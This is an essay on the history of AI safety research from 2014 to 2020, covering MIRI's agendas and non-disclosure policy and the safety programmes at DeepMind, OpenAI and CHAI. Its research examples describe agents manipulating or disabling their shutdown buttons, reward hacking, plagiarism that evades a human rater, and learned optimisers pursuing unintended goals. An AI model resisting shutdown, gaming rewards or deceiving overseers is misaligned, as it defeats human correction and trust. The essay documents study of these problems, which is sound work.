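MIRI was already publishing less before it made its research private by default in November 2018. Larks wrote that it had published essentially nothing in 2018 apart from a few posts. The only formal MIRI papers that Riedel and Deibel found for 2020 were old preprints that journals had published that year. MIRI's research team had grown to 20 by then, so the database was missing the work of one of the largest groups in the field.

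The 2018 count can be roughly corrected. MIRI had about 13 of the field's 50 full-time safety researchers that September, or 26%. If it had written as many papers per researcher as the rest of the field, it would have added about eight to the 24 in the recount. If all eight had been on agent foundations, that subject would have accounted for 11 of 32 papers, or 34%, and systems that learn would have accounted for half.

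This correction probably credits agent foundations with too many papers. MIRI was expanding its new private research faster than its older agenda, so the missing papers would not all have belonged to the tradition that outsiders associated with MIRI. The correction also assumes that private research would have produced as many publishable results as public research. Larks pointed out that a group might publish nothing because its results are dangerous or because it has no results, and that donors cannot tell which.

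The bias grows in the two years before GPT-3. Papers from 2019 and early 2020 make agent foundations look smaller than it was, while MIRI's headcount and budget from those years would overstate it if all of MIRI's staff were counted towards it. MIRI also lost some support because of its secrecy. Larks had donated to MIRI for many years because few others would do its research, but stopped in 2018 over the lack of disclosure and decided to give to CHAI, whose published work had been impressive in both quantity and quality.

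## What MIRI worked on

MIRI announced research programmes in 2014, 2016 and 2017, and only the 2016 one was explicitly about machine learning. MIRI published too little after 2017 for publication counts to show how far it carried out its plans. Its strategy posts and its staff's later comments are better evidence, although MIRI wrote many of the posts to attract donors or recruits, and most describe what it intended to do.

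### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein organised the 2014 agenda around six topics. Four concern how to design an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has. The other two concern how to make agents that tolerate their designers' mistakes and how to give them good goals. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that few other people were studying. For example, they considered program verification crucial but left it out because many researchers already worked on it. The agenda may therefore cover only part of the work that MIRI considered useful.

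Two of the four topics on reliable agents are decision theory, which includes the problem of a program that faces its own copy, and logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated logical uncertainty with an imaginary box that has one chute for dropping in a ball, two chutes where the ball might come out, and a complicated machine inside. Ordinary probability theory can represent doubt about which machine the box contains, but it assumes that anyone who knew the exact machine would also know where the ball would come out. A real reasoner might have the full blueprint and still lack the time to work this out.

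MIRI wanted rules for assigning probabilities to statements that logic already determines to be true or false. Such rules should not give a short contradiction a probability of 1, but they could not respect every logical implication without unlimited computation. *Logical Induction* was MIRI's best-known partial answer.

MIRI's work on tolerating mistakes included corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, gave a simple example in a talk at Google that MIRI published. A broom with a suspend button has the task of filling a cauldron. The broom maximises U_normal while the button is off and U_suspend while the button is on. U_normal is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. U_suspend is 1 if the broom has shut down and 0 otherwise.

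Suppose the broom has a 90% chance of filling the cauldron but can shut down with certainty. It expects a score of 0.9 with the button off and 1 with the button on, so it has a reason to get someone to press the button. One repair is to add a constant to the score for shutting down:

θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend].

Here θ is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Both states are now worth 0.9, so the broom gains nothing by influencing the button. But it now acts as if nobody will ever press the button. It would accept an update that deleted the button's code, or build a helper that ignored the button. Soares said MIRI had not found a method that avoided all of these problems.

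None of this requires a system that learns from data. Machine learning had a small place in MIRI's first agenda, in the choice of an agent's goals. Soares and Fallenstein thought nobody could write out human intentions by hand, so an agent would have to learn them. They warned that an agent trained on examples of happy people labelled "good" might build simple mechanical figures that mimic happiness. To avoid this, the agent would have to notice what its examples left undecided and ask its operators. They considered inverse reinforcement learning a good start on modelling those operators.

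### The 2016 agenda

In May 2016, six months before Christiano's essay on prosaic AGI, MIRI (2016) announced plans to study what would follow if techniques similar to machine learning at the time produced AGI. Half of its team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time on this for at least a year. Taylor credited Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, with many of the initial ideas. According to a comment on one of MIRI's 2016 fundraising posts, the agenda was meant for a pessimistic scenario in which AGI was close and AI methods were not much more principled than deep learning.

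MIRI's older agenda was called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" until July, when MIRI released a new agenda on machine learning and renamed the older one "Agent Foundations", partly to distinguish the two. "Agent Foundations" became the usual name for the tradition that supposedly crowded out machine learning.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out the new agenda, which has eight problems. One, carried over from 2014, is noticing what the examples leave undecided. Taylor and colleagues illustrated it with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers then found that it had learned to measure brightness, because every Soviet tank had been photographed in sunshine and every American tank under cloud.

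A method called KWIK learning, for "knows what it knows", would handle the tanks better. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits its examples and labels a new example only when they all give the same label. Here the two hypotheses would be that the label depends on the type of tank and that it depends on brightness. They give different labels for an American tank in sunshine, so the learner requests the label from a person. The answer eliminates the brightness hypothesis. Under certain conditions, the learner makes no critical errors and makes only a limited number of requests. But the guarantee requires one of the hypotheses to be correct, and researchers had efficient algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses. Extending the method to neural networks was an open problem.

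Informed oversight, another of the eight, concerns how a person can judge a system's work. A system rewarded for writing novels that a reader rates highly might copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. Even a reader much cleverer than the system might miss this, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. Christiano had suggested training the system to produce a report with each novel, such as a list of the books it drew on. Nobody knew what such a report should contain in general, since the system might misbehave in ways the designers had not considered.

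Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would keep working on systems much more capable than any in 2016, and guarantees as strong as one that a system will eventually make no significant mistakes. They wrote about machine learning but mainly proposed theoretical work. In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) described the goal as developing formal models and theoretical tools for systems qualitatively similar to those of the time.

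### What became of the 2016 agenda

About a year later, Taylor explained why she had stopped working on these problems. Progress had been slow, and although she had made some headway on identifying ambiguities, the approach now looked like a dead end. She and her colleagues had chosen problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, but they had no strong intuition about how to solve them. For many, it was unclear what would count as a solution. Good results were easier to recognise in agent foundations, and researchers there had produced several.

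Taylor also wrote that although she officially led the agenda, she had mostly done other things, including work on logical induction, which had made the official story "somewhat misleading". She was describing only her own work, but the lead researcher's account of how she spent her time is much better evidence than an announcement made before the work began. She later left MIRI.

MIRI's publications are consistent with her account. Larks had thought the 2016 turn towards machine learning was a mistake, but concluded from MIRI's 2017 output that it had changed direction less than expected. Most of the work still looked like agent foundations. The MIRI papers Larks discussed that year included two on decision theory and a simplified presentation of logical induction. Critch's paper had "reinforcement learning" in its title, but it proved that an AI serving two parties with different beliefs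 gives more weight over time to the party whose beliefs turn out to be more accurate. Ryan Carey's paper was probably the closest to the new agenda. It was about how a robot that learns a person's goals might ignore a shutdown command if its initial assumptions were badly wrong.

This evidence lowers the estimated machine-learning share among the four largest technical groups at the end of 2016. The share was 67% to 72% when half of MIRI's effort was counted as machine learning. If the three researchers spent a third of their time on the new agenda, they contributed one full-time equivalent, and the share falls to between 43% and 52%. That fraction is a guess, but Taylor's account makes it more plausible that they spent a third of their time on the agenda than most of it.

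### New directions and non-disclosure

During 2017, MIRI's senior staff decided that AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). They also started new projects, which *2017 in review* (2018) described as relying much more on hands-on programming and experimentation. That could easily sound like a move towards machine learning.

MIRI's work was closer to the opposite of prosaic alignment. It avoided current methods because it expected an AGI built on them to be too opaque to align. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares (2018) described a search for new foundations for optimisation, the process of finding whatever scores best on some measure. MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to their parameters, and hoped this alternative would be transparent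 from the start. Its researchers wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell, and Soares said they were not particularly focused on deep neural networks. He warned that their algorithms would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon.

Soares presented the new work as another approach to the confusions that had motivated agent foundations, which continued alongside it. He wrote that people who were not excited about logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either. MIRI could now use engineers, whereas it had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician.

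In the same update, Soares explained that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. One of his reasons was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI's results, he said, might resemble interval arithmetic, which computes with a lower and an upper bound for each number. This shows how large the errors might be but does not make computers faster, and MIRI should publish results like that widely. But they might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though nobody could have classified images with it alone. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of result it would get.

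Soares also thought the policy would speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had found themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. But he expected substantial drawbacks, including more difficulty recruiting, raising money and getting outside criticism.

Soares, who led the main agent-foundations organisation, felt like an outsider in 2018. He wrote that most people in the field "look at us kind of funny" when MIRI got excited about logical induction. He also called Christiano, the leading advocate of prosaic alignment, a top-tier researcher who was directly tackling the core problems. Soares was justifying MIRI's retreat from explaining its work publicly, so he had a reason to stress how little outsiders understood MIRI, but he had no obvious reason to flatter Christiano.

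### The dispute between Leech and Bensinger

In 2020 Leech wrote that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on its machine-learning agenda, apparently to cover the possibility of prosaic AGI. He took the figure from MIRI's announcement. A commenter replied that, from what they had heard, MIRI had never done much of this work because the key researchers had left. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed, and said researchers still looked at the problems periodically but mostly did not find them tractable enough to focus on heavily.

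Bensinger went further and doubted that any of MIRI's major programmes, including the 2016 agenda, had focused on prosaic alignment. He distinguished the claim that prosaic AGI can be aligned from two weaker ones: that AGI may come from descendants of current techniques, and that studying machine learning can improve people's understanding of alignment. He thought the 2016 agenda was based on some combination of the weaker claims, along with the view that aligning AGI would take deep new insights into intelligence. Leech accepted the correction and noted it in his post.

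Bensinger was right about how MIRI had spent its time, but his argument about definitions is weaker. Christiano defined prosaic AGI by how people would build it, and thought aligning it was worth attempting even if the attempt might fail, so a researcher can work on prosaic alignment while expecting it to require new insights. In May 2016, MIRI asked a question close to Christiano's, about AGI built from techniques like current ones. But Bensinger wrote in July 2016 that the agenda was for AI "relatively directly descended" from current methods, which leaves room for new ideas about intelligence. The 2016 agenda is best treated as a borderline case of prosaic alignment that MIRI did little to carry out.

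### MIRI's work under the three senses

MIRI did some machine-learning-based work, in the broad sense, throughout the period, but nothing in its documents shows that this ever reached half of its research. MIRI's labels probably understate the machine-learning share a little. In 2018 it told donors that a forthcoming paper by Evan Hubinger and others was among its agent-foundations results, and Larks later tagged the published version, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the same way. But the paper is about trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal their designers intended, so by subject it belongs with machine learning.

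The clearest example of prosaic alignment work in Christiano's strict sense is also Hubinger's. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he described his 2020 overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI as covering the leading prosaic alignment proposals. But this was largely the public work of one researcher in a team of about twenty, and it is weak evidence of what the organisation prioritised.

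On language-model alignment, the narrowest sense of prosaic alignment, the documents contain a problem statement but no sign of experiments. Taylor and colleagues asked how to train a system to answer questions in ordinary language as a particular person would, given many of that person's earlier answers. They considered training it against a second system that tries to tell its answers from the person's. If the second system could judge grammar but not content, the first would learn to write grammatical answers that might be wrong. They described this difficulty several years before it became a practical one for language models, but the work was one part of an agenda that MIRI soon set aside.

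### What the unpublished work leaves unknown

In December 2020 MIRI reported that the directions it had started in 2017 had been its largest focus for several years and had "largely failed". It had also been running many other programmes, most of them private too, and it warned that its public work was unrepresentative. It did not say how it divided researchers' time, so the largest focus might have taken 30% of it or 80%. Nobody outside MIRI can check whether any of the private experiments used neural networks.

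MIRI's later history of its priorities also does not list the 2016 agenda as a separate period. It dates the focus on agent foundations from 2013 and the shift to an "engineering-heavy" set of directions to 2017–2020. By this account, agent foundations in the narrow sense was no longer the main focus even at MIRI in the three years before GPT-3. It is debatable whether the new directions still belonged to the same tradition, because Soares described them as closely connected to the older work. If they did, nearly all of MIRI's growth can be attributed to that tradition; otherwise, a sizeable body of research was neither agent foundations nor prosaic alignment.

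## Safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley, 2016–2020

While MIRI was moving its research out of public view, three groups that worked mainly on learning systems were growing at DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco and CHAI in Berkeley. The earliest dated records of all three are from 2016. Each group published documents setting out its priorities, and these are the best evidence of whether the researchers wanted to align advanced AI built with existing methods, which is the strict sense of prosaic alignment, or to make machine-learning systems safer in general.

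### The researchers who moved in 2016

DeepMind's published safety work began in partnership with FHI. In June 2016, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind were about to present a paper on interrupting reinforcement learning agents, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016). They wanted people to be able to stop such an agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. The University of Oxford quoted Orseau as calling the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research".

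Later that year DeepMind hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega for its safety group. Business Insider reported the hires but could not tell when the group had formed. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge.

Leike came from the theory of idealised agents, having written his doctoral thesis on AIXI under Marcus Hutter, as he recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). He showed that AIXI is not objectively the best possible agent, because its behaviour depends on the universal computer used to define it. He also worked with MIRI on a problem with AIXI's assumption that a computer program generates its environment. No program can compute AIXI, so AIXI cannot correctly model a world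 that contains another AIXI. Leike and his collaborators designed a variant that can.

Leike said he chose theory in 2012 because nobody knew what AGI would look like, and he wanted results that would hold regardless. Then deep reinforcement learning succeeded at Atari games and Go, and he concluded that it was promising. His theoretical tools were not much use for studying it. Mathematicians can prove how fast a program will learn when it stores a separate value for every situation, but these guarantees fail once it has to generalise between situations, sometimes even when there are only two situations. Experiments on working agents offered steady progress instead.

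Farquhar reported in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* that several key researchers moved from MIRI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016, but he did not name them. Leike fits the description, though he remained a research associate at FHI. Christiano is the closest match from MIRI, since he had written papers with its researchers, but he joined OpenAI from a doctorate at Berkeley. Farquhar thought the moves had probably raised spending more than output, but he said a researcher might conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind as elsewhere.

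These moves make it harder to describe the field as two rival camps. Some of the people who built DeepMind's machine-learning safety programme knew the mathematics of idealised agents well and had decided they would learn more from experiments.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known research agenda of 2016, came from outside DeepMind and CHAI. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. They thanked Legg and Orseau of DeepMind for feedback and Jessica Taylor of MIRI for discussions.

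Amodei explained his reasons to Conn (2016), in *Transcript*. While working on speech recognition, he had seen systems that did very well on clear recordings of unaccented American English fail badly on accents or background noise. He found research on such failures scattered among unrelated papers on particular applications. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky on machines smarter than people and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to stick for now to the kinds of system that already existed. He and his co-authors aimed to work between these two bodies of research.

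"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour and sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. It illustrated all five of its problems with an office-cleaning robot.

| Source of the accident | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
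| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it no longer sees one |
| The objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone because it cannot ask about every object |
| The learning process goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The learning process goes wrong | Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

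Amodei and colleagues reviewed possible solutions and openly discussed their weaknesses. One way to discourage side effects is to subtract a penalty for changing the world. The simplest penalty is the distance d(sₜ, s₀) between the state of the office at time t and its state when the robot starts. But if someone puts a mug on a desk, the robot incurs a penalty for the mug and has a reason to take it away.

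A better penalty compares sₜ with the state the office would have reached if the robot had done nothing. The mug appears in both states, so it adds nothing to the penalty. This version fails when doing nothing is harmful, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops.

A third idea is to penalise the robot for having influence. One measure of influence, from information theory, is empowerment, which is roughly how much information the robot's choice of actions can carry into its future surroundings. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot with a button that can cut the power to a million homes has only one bit of empowerment, since it either presses the button or does not. Empowerment measures how finely the robot can control its surroundings, not how much damage it can do.

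"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" belongs to alignment work in the broad sense, as its discussion of related efforts shows. There, Amodei and colleagues grouped FHI and MIRI under a "futurist community" and described their own subject, by contrast, as "the empirical study of practical safety problems in modern machine learning systems". They also thought that talk of superintelligence could lead to needless speculation and wasn't necessary for a productive discussion of accidents.

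Amodei, Christiano and their co-authors also had AGI in mind when they wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They expected the problems it described to become more important as systems grew more capable, and Christiano published his essay on prosaic AGI five months later. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, from July 2017, Amodei held that the most valuable safety research would also help with present problems and could be done like any other machine-learning research. On that view, a researcher has little reason to separate the two purposes. Krakovna, who had not yet joined DeepMind, called the paper a milestone in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016) and considered it relevant to both near-term and long-term safety.

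### DeepMind's programme

In November 2017, DeepMind's safety researchers set out their own list of problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) and turned the problems into simple test environments, each a small grid of squares. The paper's eight authors included Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders.

Each environment has a reward R, which the agent sees and learns from, and a performance function R*, which measures what the designers want and is hidden from the agent. If R and R* are the same, the problem is one of robustness, because the agent has the right goal but must pursue it in difficult conditions. If they differ, the problem is one of specification, as when an agent gains reward by disabling its own off-switch. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that judging an agent by a score it cannot see might seem unfair, but argued that such situations were likely in practice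 and that a well-designed algorithm could still find the right behaviour.

Although the 2017 paper used toy environments, Leike and colleagues wrote that they had selected its problems with "the safety of very powerful artificial agents" in mind, and gave AGI as an example. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to the same environments with agents built on language models.

In September 2018 DeepMind's researchers added a third category. Krakovna announced their safety blog in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018), and its first post, by Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Leike later explained the categories to the Future of Life Institute. Specification means getting a system to do what its designers want, which is what he and his colleagues usually meant by alignment. Robustness means the system copes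 with disturbances such as adversarial inputs. Assurance means finding out how safe the system is by testing it, looking inside it or proving things about it.

Most of the problems in *Concrete Problems* concern specification, such as side effects and reward hacking, or robustness, such as distributional shift. Assurance, the third category, covers interpretability and formal verification, which the 2017 paper had left out because they were hard to turn into grid environments.

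The three categories apply equally well to a self-driving car and to AGI, so they do not show which sense of alignment DeepMind meant. The DeepMind web page *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful* applied them to AI systems "both now and in the future", which is the broad sense. Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, also took a broad view. According to 80,000 Hours, he regarded safety as a central part of designing any AI system, much as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing a bridge.

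The strict sense appears two months after the blog's launch, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Leike, Legg and four others proposed training a model to learn from a user's feedback which outcomes the user wants, while using reinforcement learning to train an agent to produce outcomes that the model scores highly.

They expected some tasks to become too complicated for any user to judge. For these they suggested training helper agents in the same way, each to assess one part of the result. Leike gave the example of an agent that designs a computer chip. Nobody could check the whole design, but one helper could estimate the chip's speed and another how hot it would get, and the user could judge the design from their reports. As of December 2019 this recursive version was only an idea, and nobody had worked out how much the helpers' errors would accumulate from one level to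 the next.

The plan assumes that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because someone who can tell whether the answer is right could have given it. Leike and his co-authors argued that it holds if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

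They wanted methods that could "scale to agents with superhuman performance in a wide variety of general domains", and they framed the whole plan in terms of deep reinforcement learning. The proposal therefore meets both parts of Christiano's definition, advanced AI and existing methods. It is slightly more general than his, since they thought most of it would also work with learning systems other than neural networks. They also warned that success was not guaranteed.

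In 2019 Leike said he was most excited by approaches that "can work with existing deep learning and scale to AGI and beyond". Few researchers of the period came closer to Christiano's position, and Leike's argument for it was similar. He did not think anyone knew whether deep reinforcement learning would lead to AGI, but he thought safety researchers should plan for the possibility because companies were putting enormous resources into scaling up deep learning.

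By then Leike led the agent alignment team, one of three within DeepMind's technical AGI safety group. The second team did more theoretical work, modelling the incentives that agents would have in different situations. The third studied the behaviour and internal workings of DeepMind's best agents. Other people at DeepMind worked on adversarial inputs, fairness and verification. Leike called this a portfolio, since nobody knew which approach would succeed.

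### OpenAI's programme

Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016, a few months after it started work. A year later he said the safety team was himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks (Wiblin 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). By November he was team lead for safety research, and the team worked on robustness and alignment (Charrington 2017, *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei*). Koehler's *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* indicates that OpenAI had more than one safety team by 2020. Christiano eventually ran the one on language models. Amodei's sister Daniela told Perry, in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, that he left with six colleagues to found Anthropic at the start of 2021.

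Amodei described OpenAI's work to Wiblin as "following the gradient to a more general artificial intelligence and making it safe". The gradient is the direction in which a training procedure adjusts a network, so the phrase suggests reaching AGI by improving current methods step by step. That fits the strict sense of prosaic alignment, although Amodei was speaking off the cuff and describing the whole organisation.

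His account of his own research was less clear-cut. He said that the same kind of thing can go wrong with an AGI as with a simple agent playing a video game, so he preferred to study types of failure regardless of how powerful the system was. He also disagreed with people at MIRI who thought that catastrophe was the default outcome, or that avoiding it required solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem. He thought there might be a better than even chance that how to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. He compared safety research to a fire alarm, which is worth installing even if there is never a fire.

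OpenAI's 2018 charter was explicitly about AGI. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better than even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. It also expected to publish less of its research in future. The charter is good evidence that OpenAI took advanced AI seriously, but it does not commit the organisation to any method of aligning it.

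The publications of OpenAI's safety team are better evidence of its method. The team wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with DeepMind in 2017. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Leike said he hoped that learning objectives from feedback would be a small step towards giving AGI the right goals. OpenAI followed the 2017 paper in 2018 with papers on debate and on training a strong system with the help of weaker ones. All three used existing machine-learning methods to address problems that matter most for advanced AI.

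By the end of 2019 OpenAI and DeepMind had begun to differ over what kind of system to align. Leike observed that much of the discussion at OpenAI and the non-profit Ought centred on question-answering systems and fine-tuning language models. He preferred to work on agents that take sequences of actions, because he expected people to build them whatever safety researchers recommended. OpenAI's alignment researchers were therefore already turning towards language five months before GPT-3.

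### CHAI and uncertain machines

CHAI's central idea was published in June 2016, two months before the centre opened. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Stuart Russell and three Berkeley colleagues gave a formal account of how a machine could serve people without knowing in advance what they want (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016). The paper describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what earns it.

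Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the robot only watches and that the human acts as if alone. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contrasts this with a human and a robot preparing a meal together. The human wants a salad, but the robot cannot tell whether the plan is salad or soup. The human might start by chopping an onion if working alone, since it suits either dish. With the robot helping, it is better to take out the salad bowl first, because this shows the robot that it can start washing lettuce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as one would alone is not the best strategy in such games.

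The safety argument is that a robot unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner approves only good plans, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7. So it prefers to let the owner control the off-switch. Leike and colleagues listed this kind of uncertainty among the proposed solutions to their off-switch problem.

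The benefit of asking the owner depends on the owner's judgement and on how uncertain the robot is about its plan. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, letting the owner decide is worth 7 − 10e, so the robot would rather act alone once e exceeds 0.3. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by asking. Ryan Carey examined a weakness of this kind in a MIRI paper.

CHAI's work only partly fits either sense. Its researchers defined value alignment as "ensuring that robots optimize for what people want", and used "robot" for any AI agent. They shared the aim of prosaic alignment but did not assume that current methods would produce AGI. Russell's group wanted to change the objective that designers give a machine, whatever the training technique.

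In practice much of the centre's work used machine learning, and two of Russell's colleagues, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, specialised in robotics. They also supervised Rohin Shah, who summarised the field's new research weekly in the *Alignment Newsletter*, according to a Future of Life Institute podcast. Dragan and Shah later joined DeepMind and, with Legg, described its plans for AGI safety in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025).

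### FHI and Ought

FHI did limited technical work in 2014, and its later work was mostly theoretical. Amodei and colleagues described its research as focused on how future AI systems might learn or carry out people's preferences. Armstrong's paper with Orseau was closer to machine learning, because it showed which standard reinforcement-learning algorithms people can interrupt safely and how to modify some of the others. FHI also had ties to the company teams. Leike was an FHI associate, and Filan lists Christiano as one in 2021.

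Christiano was also on the board of Ought, which studied whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into many small ones and solving each separately. Ought hoped machine learning would eventually take over the small steps, so its purpose was close to prosaic alignment in the strict sense. But its early experiments mostly used people, because the models of the time could not do the work.

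### Purposes and team sizes by 2018

By the end of 2018, OpenAI's safety team, Leike's team at DeepMind and Ought were working on prosaic alignment in the strict sense. The broad sense was more common among DeepMind's other researchers and in *Concrete Problems*. CHAI was also concerned with advanced AI but did not make the same assumption about methods. OpenAI and DeepMind were both trying to build AGI with machine learning, so prosaic alignment was the main approach of the people best placed to apply it.

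Safety researchers were a small part of OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI had about 55 staff in July 2017, and its two safety researchers were less than 4% of them. A third researcher would have raised this to about 5%. Amodei also spent some of his time on projects that he did not consider strictly safety work. At the end of 2016, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers among several hundred employees, or around 1%. Eight people wrote the gridworlds paper a year later, but one was a founder with many other duties and another also worked in Australia. CHAI's whole purpose was safety, although its professors also did other research.

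The OpenAI figure also helps narrow the earlier estimate of how much of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant paid for alignment research. A share of 10% looked plausible given the company's state at the end of 2016, but by headcount it was closer to 5% in mid-2017, a few months after the grant. At 5%, machine-learning work would have accounted for 32% of the field's spending that year, against 18% for MIRI. Safety researchers may have cost more than the average employee, especially if their experiments used a lot of computing, which would raise the share a little. OpenAI had several safety teams by 2020, but the rest of the company had also grown, so the share in later years could have been higher or lower.

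## What machine-learning safety research studied: reward-trained agents more than language

Before GPT-3, the safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley seldom worked with language. They mostly studied agents in simulated worlds, such as video games, small grids and robot simulations, partly because of what they expected advanced AI to be.

### The argument from reinforcement learning

In his 2016 essay, Christiano predicted that people who built prosaic AGI would most likely train it by reinforcement learning, because other methods would need new ideas to reach superhuman performance. The main alternative was imitation, in which a system copies what people do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* explains that even a perfect imitator can only do as well as the person it copies, apart from being faster and more consistent. An agent rewarded for winning can do better than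 people. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo once turned a game in its favour with a move that no human would have recommended.

Leike and his co-authors also thought reinforcement learning was general enough to describe essentially every economically valuable task that people do on a computer. A program would observe the screen, act through the mouse and keyboard, and receive reward for results its user wants.

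The argument is about how a system might surpass people, with little on how it would first acquire broad knowledge. GPT-3 acquired its breadth by predicting human writing, which is a kind of imitation. Leike and his co-authors came close to anticipating this when they suggested that an agent that already understood concepts such as fairness and cooperation might need much less feedback, and mentioned learning from the large amount of existing prose and video. But natural language was only one of ten approaches they listed for improving their method.

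Experiments were also easier to check in simulated worlds than in conversation, where quality has no exact score. An Atari game keeps one, so researchers can hide it from an agent, train the agent on human feedback instead, and then use the score to see how well it did.

### Games between a person and a robot

The Berkeley group began with theory. To illustrate their cooperative game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a person and a robot making office supplies. The person first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the person knows.

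Suppose θ is 0.49, so that a staple is worth 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each item, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that the person prefers staples and would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect people to teach a robot rather than simply show it their best performance.

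Their experiment used a grid on which some areas were more rewarding than others. A simulated person steered the robot for half the time, and the robot then acted alone from a random starting point. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after a demonstration planned to teach it than after one that collected as much reward as possible. The teaching demonstration visited several rewarding areas, while the other went to the best one and stayed there. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later exponentially reduced the computation needed, which allowed the group to solve larger games.

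Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot has a reason to let people switch it off. The robot can act at once, which is worth U to the person. It can also propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or press the switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0},

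where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. For the earlier plan that had a 70% chance of being good, Δ is 7 − 4 = 3 if the person never makes a mistake.

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that a robot never has an incentive to stop a rational person from switching it off, and that it has a positive incentive to allow this if it thinks its planned action could be either good or bad for the person. A robot that is certain of the action's value has an incentive to prevent the person from switching it off as soon as the person might make a mistake. That isn't always bad, and the paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off-switch. The paper is entirely mathematical, and nobody trained a system for it.

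### Learning from human preferences

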